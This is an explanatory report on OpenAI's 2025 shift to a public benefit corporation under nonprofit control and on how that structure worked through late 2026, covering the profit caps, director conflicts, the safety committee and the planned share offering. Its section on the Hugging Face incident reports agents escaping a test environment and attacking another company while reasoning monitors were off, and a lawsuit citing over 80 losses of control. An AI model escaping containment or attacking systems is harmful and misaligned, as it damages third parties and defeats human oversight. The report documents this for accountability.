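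### The profit caps and what replaced them

OpenAI had confirmed in May that it would abolish the profit caps. The October terms showed part of what the nonprofit received in return: 26 percent of the PBC and a warrant for more shares. At a valuation of about $500 billion, 26 percent was worth $130 billion.

In January 2025, the press had reported a figure of about $30 billion for the nonprofit's stake. That was 19 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from October 2024, or 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking from investors. Some of the increase to $130 billion came from OpenAI's higher valuation. At $500 billion, 9 to 19 percent would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion, so the increase in the nonprofit's percentage added between $35 billion and $85 billion.

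The 2019 structure is a harder comparison. The nonprofit's ordinary stake in the LLC was only about 2 percent, according to press reports from 2023, but it also had the right to everything above the caps. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI eventually had $10 trillion to distribute and the caps limited investors and employees to $2 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $8 trillion under the old terms. A 26 percent share would bring it $2.6 trillion, so the warrant would have to supply another $5.4 trillion to match that. But if the caps added up to $9 trillion, the nonprofit would have received only $1 trillion under the old terms and would be better off with the shares alone.

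The warrant is meant to give the nonprofit more if OpenAI is extraordinarily successful. It pays only if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, which would value the company at more than $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain described this as a tenfold rise over the next 15 years. OpenAI says more specifically that the number of extra shares depends on how far the price exceeds a set level when the warrant expires after 15 years. On that description, the nonprofit would get nothing from the warrant if the price rose twelvefold but was back below that level at expiry.

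Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the warrant makes up for the lost profits. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide at a given price. It also has not disclosed the details of the profit caps in force before the restructuring, so the value of what the nonprofit gave up is unknown. Even if both sets of terms were public, the answer would depend on how likely OpenAI is to become valuable enough for them to matter.

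Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, still estimated the transfer from the nonprofit to investors at hundreds of billions of dollars in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Transformer reported that he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. His argument depends on AGI making OpenAI worth trillions, but OpenAI had designed the caps for that possibility. OpenAI replied in general terms that the shares and warrant together positioned the nonprofit to become the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

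California agreed not to object partly on the basis that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The attorneys general had information that the public did not, so their acceptance is some evidence that the deal was fair, but it does not let anyone else check the calculation.

Not For Private Gain also worried about the warrant's effect on safety. A large reward if the share price rises tenfold by a fixed date gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, and the nonprofit's own committee decides whether to delay a model. The certificate bars the committee from considering the financial interests of stockholders, including the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's directors will still know what a delay might cost it.

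### Control of AGI

When the critics published their letter in August, OpenAI was renegotiating Microsoft's rights to AGI. Under the existing contract Microsoft had none, so OpenAI could have built AGI and kept it off the market if the nonprofit judged that this was best for humanity.

The new contract removed that exclusion. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel verifies. The nonprofit also lost the right to govern AGI, except for its powers over safety and the choice of directors. It could still halt the release of a dangerous AGI system, but it had no direct say in who could use a safe one or how to divide the profits.

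Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created its business in 2019 to pay for AGI that a nonprofit would govern. It accepted that the attorneys general would have found it hard to win this concession, since OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public and investors would want a claim on its most valuable product.

The PBC must provide, free of charge, the research, intellectual property, models and staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its own work. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The memorandum leaves open which of them owns the intellectual property.

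### The Charter

California's memorandum requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which it says describes the principles the PBC will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain interpreted this as renewing the promise to assist a safety-conscious rival. It quoted a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

It is still a weak commitment. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The memorandum also doesn't require OpenAI to get the nonprofit's approval or notify California before revising the Charter. The attorneys general could still cite the Charter as evidence of what the mission means when they judge the nonprofit's conduct. Not For Private Gain hoped they would, because the promise shows that OpenAI's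 purpose is to make AGI go well, even if someone else builds it.

### The operating agreement

The last question concerned the LLC's operating agreement, which OpenAI has not published in full. The public can see that the new certificate puts the mission first in fewer decisions, but without the full agreement it cannot calculate how much money the nonprofit gave up.

The new structure is more open in one respect, because anyone can read the PBC's certificate and the agreements with the two states. But some of the most important details are in private contracts. One contains the SSC's right to approve the PBC's actions, and another contains the nonprofit's right to staff and technology. The PBC must send the approval contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it.

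### Verdicts on the deal

Jennings said the agreement required "primacy for safety and security" and that she and Bonta would hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Delaware's Senator Chris Coons welcomed a solution that kept a nonprofit in control and gave OpenAI the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

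Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after its talks with the attorneys general and that these changes had improved it. He claimed the structure had the industry's "strongest representation of mission-focused governance", and announced that the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. He gave no timetable for spending it.

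Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal and promised to keep fighting the restructuring in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, co-president Robert Weissman said the restructuring entrenched a status quo in which the nonprofit was at the "beck and call" of the business it was supposed to run. Public Citizen had argued since the December plan that, if OpenAI separated the nonprofit from the business, the nonprofit should dissolve and its wealth should go to independent charities.

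Not For Private Gain judged the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It gave most weight to the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions and to the nonprofit's power to halt a release. It said how OpenAI used these powers might matter more than their legal form, and named five things to watch over the following year: how directors handled their two sets of duties, whether the nonprofit appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise, whether it chose a qualified chief executive other than Altman, whether the SSC got its own full-time staff, and how much OpenAI told the public.

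## How the new structure has worked since October 2025

By December 2026, OpenAI had clearly met one of Not For Private Gain's five indicators, because the nonprofit had a new director who was an AI safety expert and sat only on the nonprofit's board. The evidence on the other four was incomplete or discouraging. The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked another company. California sued over the attack in November.

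Two groups of critics have graded OpenAI's record. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI against the 20 conditions in the October 2025 agreements. It found compliance with five and partial compliance with one, and it suspected breaches of three. It presumed compliance with another eight, where it had seen no sign of a breach but usually had little evidence of compliance either. It could not yet judge the remaining three.

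The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". EyesOnOpenAI probably published it, since the report card links to a document on the website that hosts the coalition's letters.

### Directors with two loyalties

In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. By October, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the PBC's board.

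OpenAI has said little about how these nine directors keep their duties separate. Not For Private Gain asked it to describe any conflicts that had come up and what the directors decided, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. OpenAI still defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, but that does not answer those questions.

Elon Musk's lawsuit produced more evidence about the directors' financial interests. The case went to trial in federal court in the spring of 2026 and OpenAI won, as Law360 reported. But court filings showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The two critics' reports together list these ties:

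| Director | Outside interest | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Shares in Helion Energy (about $1.7 billion), Cerebras and others | Helion is discussing power sales to OpenAI; Cerebras has a $20 billion contract with it |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; shares in Cerebras | Quora's Poe platform is a major customer |
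| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | BNY is a customer |

The report card calls the pattern "self-dealing". Its best example is OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the October agreements. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares in Cerebras, a clear conflict of interest. Whether the contract was self-dealing depends on the price OpenAI paid and who approved it, which can't be determined from the shareholdings alone.

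These ties are also relevant to the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board easily meets a narrow reading of the requirement. But the board must also judge whether outside interests like these could compromise its members' independence. Not For Private Gain listed failure to meet this requirement as one of the three possible breaches.

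Musk's lawsuit decided only his own claims, so his defeat left open whether the directors had kept to the agreements. The House Oversight Committee, which wrote to Altman during the trial, has its own investigation. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings, to examine Altman's dealings.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

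OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Zico Kolter, who served only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked there.

The report card calls Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum", made at the last minute and for publicity after the July attack. The timing does suggest that OpenAI was responding to criticism. But the appointment came almost seven weeks before the deadline, not six as the report card says, and it went beyond the agreements, which OpenAI could have met by taking an existing director off the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain had hoped for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description.

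Christiano and Kolter are two of eleven directors, so to win a vote they would need to persuade at least four colleagues who also owe duties to the PBC.

### Who runs the Foundation

Not For Private Gain called for the nonprofit to have its own chief executive, independent of the company and qualified to oversee its safety decisions. By early September 2026 the Foundation had not appointed one. Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced the Foundation's plans and its first full-time staff in March, nearly five months after the restructuring.

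Those hires were for grantmaking. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health research, leads the work on curing diseases. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, leads the program on AI resilience, which is meant to protect society from AI's risks. Not For Private Gain called both hires promising. But in 2025 it had warned that OpenAI might avoid funding research that exposed risks in its own models, and choosing one of OpenAI's founders to lead the program does little to remove that worry.

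The New York Times valued the Foundation's assets at $167 billion in December 2026 and called it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Not For Private Gain had estimated about $190 billion in September, using the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in March and assuming that the new shares had reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 to 22.3 percent.

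In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.6 percent of $167 billion, while US law would require a private foundation to spend about 5 percent. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares that are harder to sell because the company is not yet publicly traded. Still, Not For Private Gain found the pace odd for an organization whose leaders expect AGI soon. It also worried that the Foundation might pay for things the PBC would otherwise have bought. In June, for example, the Foundation helped launch RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their own corporate funds.

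### Resources for the Safety and Security Committee

The best evidence that the SSC has real power comes from the Musk trial. Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but did not know when or why the committee had asked for the delays. The committee already existed before the restructuring, so if both delays came before October 2025, they show how it worked under the old structure.

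Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, or that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the PBC. It said the PBC may also have breached its duty to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs.

At the trial, Taylor gave something like OpenAI's answer when asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for the PBC to do the research, since it has the models and the researchers. But the agreements make the nonprofit responsible for checking the PBC's safety work, which Taylor's description leaves out.

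The report card goes further and argues that OpenAI has turned away from safety altogether. Some of its supporting claims are too strong. It says that the October agreement requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the agreement places the duty on the PBC, and it covers the nonprofit's needs in general. The report card's summary says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the details it gives spread the closures over roughly two years, so some came before the restructuring.

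It also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. Fortune found that the word "safely" had disappeared from the mission statement on a tax form released in November 2025. But that form covers 2024, the year before the restructuring, and its new wording matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The change did not alter the mission that the attorneys general enforce.

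### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its experimental models had left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Warnings came as early as May, when staff noticed unusual behavior by the agents. In late June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI made repairs after a server crashed in early July and resumed testing three days later. It later acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

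Anthropic and Meta also disclosed or faced reports of models breaking into other organizations' systems during tests, so having a nonprofit parent did not cause the problem. Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case the most serious. More importantly, OpenAI was the company with a special committee to oversee such risks.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the SSC did before the incident. By early September, OpenAI had not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Either Kolter's right to attend the PBC's board meetings had not given the committee the information it needed, or the committee knew about the warnings and failed to act or acted without effect. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a short independent study of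 the agents' behavior.

The incident also exposed a limit in the committee's powers. Its clearest power is to stop a release, and Kolter's testimony described delays before final review, but these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee's approval right may well cover dangerous tests too, though its terms remain unpublished.

Another limit is that the mission-only rule for safety matters binds the PBC's directors, while the people who decided to keep testing in June and July were employees, as far as the public record shows. Not For Private Gain listed a possible breach of the rule, and the evidence supports little more than that. The incident shows poor safety decisions, but it doesn't show that a director put money ahead of the mission.

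After the hack, OpenAI paused some training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state AI safety law it had opposed, with measures such as independent audits and controls for shutting models down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework dated from April 2025 and was due for review every year. Under the framework, OpenAI was to add safeguards before any model reached the framework's highest level of risk. But in August, OpenAI judged that its new Astra model might have reached that level in hacking ability, and it had to work out the safeguards while still training the model.

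### Public disclosure

The agreements require the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain called for the report to cover the SSC's part in the Hugging Face incident and whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also called for an account of what OpenAI had done to prepare to keep the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

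OpenAI has become more open about its models than about its governance. In September it disclosed other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, publication and settling disputes. Outside experts with such access could give the public better information than a company's own annual report, provided they can publish what they find.

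The Midas Project, which helped organize the August 2025 letter, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on losing control of a model. That may have violated California's SB 53, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published safety framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. In February, OpenAI had disputed a similar accusation about an earlier model.

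### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Both attorneys general who had approved the restructuring opened investigations after the attack. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware served one too, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued another, although Alabama has no role in supervising OpenAI's nonprofit. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

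On November 16, California sued both the Foundation and the PBC. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

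The state adds in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by handing over mostly public information and redacted messages.

The suit's legal basis matters for the critics' argument about enforcement because Bonta did not need the October 2025 agreements or charity law to sue the PBC. California pleads unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conditions that harm the public. Both laws also apply to ordinary companies. The complaint's introduction mentions neither the agreements nor charity law.

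A state can sue a PBC that endangers or misleads the public, whoever controls it, so the critics' fear that a PBC would escape the attorneys general was too broad. But California does not have to show that anyone neglected the mission to win on these grounds, so a court could decide the whole case without ruling on what the mission-only rule requires or whether the SSC did its job. The case also illustrates Tyler Whitmer's objection that lawsuits come after the harm.

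California could still use the agreements. It can sue over a breach of the memorandum in the same San Francisco court, and unfair competition law allows claims based on violations of other laws. Delaware's investigation could matter more on this point, because Jennings could use her authority over charities to ask whether the nonprofit's directors used their powers as the mission required.

California's decision to sue the Foundation as well as the company is awkward because any penalty the Foundation paid would come from money it holds for charity.

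### The planned share offering

OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering in June 2026. Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating how it handled users' safety and data, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the nonprofit Foundation's control, because its Class N stock gives it the right to appoint directors. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar noted that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Writing for EyesOnOpenAI, they urged the SEC to delay the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed what this structure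 could mean for investors.

The Foundation's ordinary shares protect its control in one way, by making it harder for other shareholders to remove the PBC's directors. If each share carries one vote, opponents need about 90 percent of the other shares when the Foundation holds 26 percent of all shares, about 86 percent when it holds 22.3 percent, and 67 percent if it sells everything. The Foundation could appoint replacements, but shareholders could keep removing directors they considered too cautious.

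The Foundation's stake could also shrink under a proposal OpenAI reportedly made in July for AI companies to give the federal government 5 percent of their shares. OpenAI has not said whether its own contribution would come from the Foundation.

An offering could also reveal information that critics have sought since 2025. A company selling shares to the public must normally disclose its directors' business dealings with it and file its most important contracts. Those filings might include the terms of the Foundation's warrant, though the SEC has proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable companies.

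Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive the offering. The October agreements protect the Class N powers, but the SSC's approval right is in a private contract, so investors and the public cannot tell what changing that right would require.
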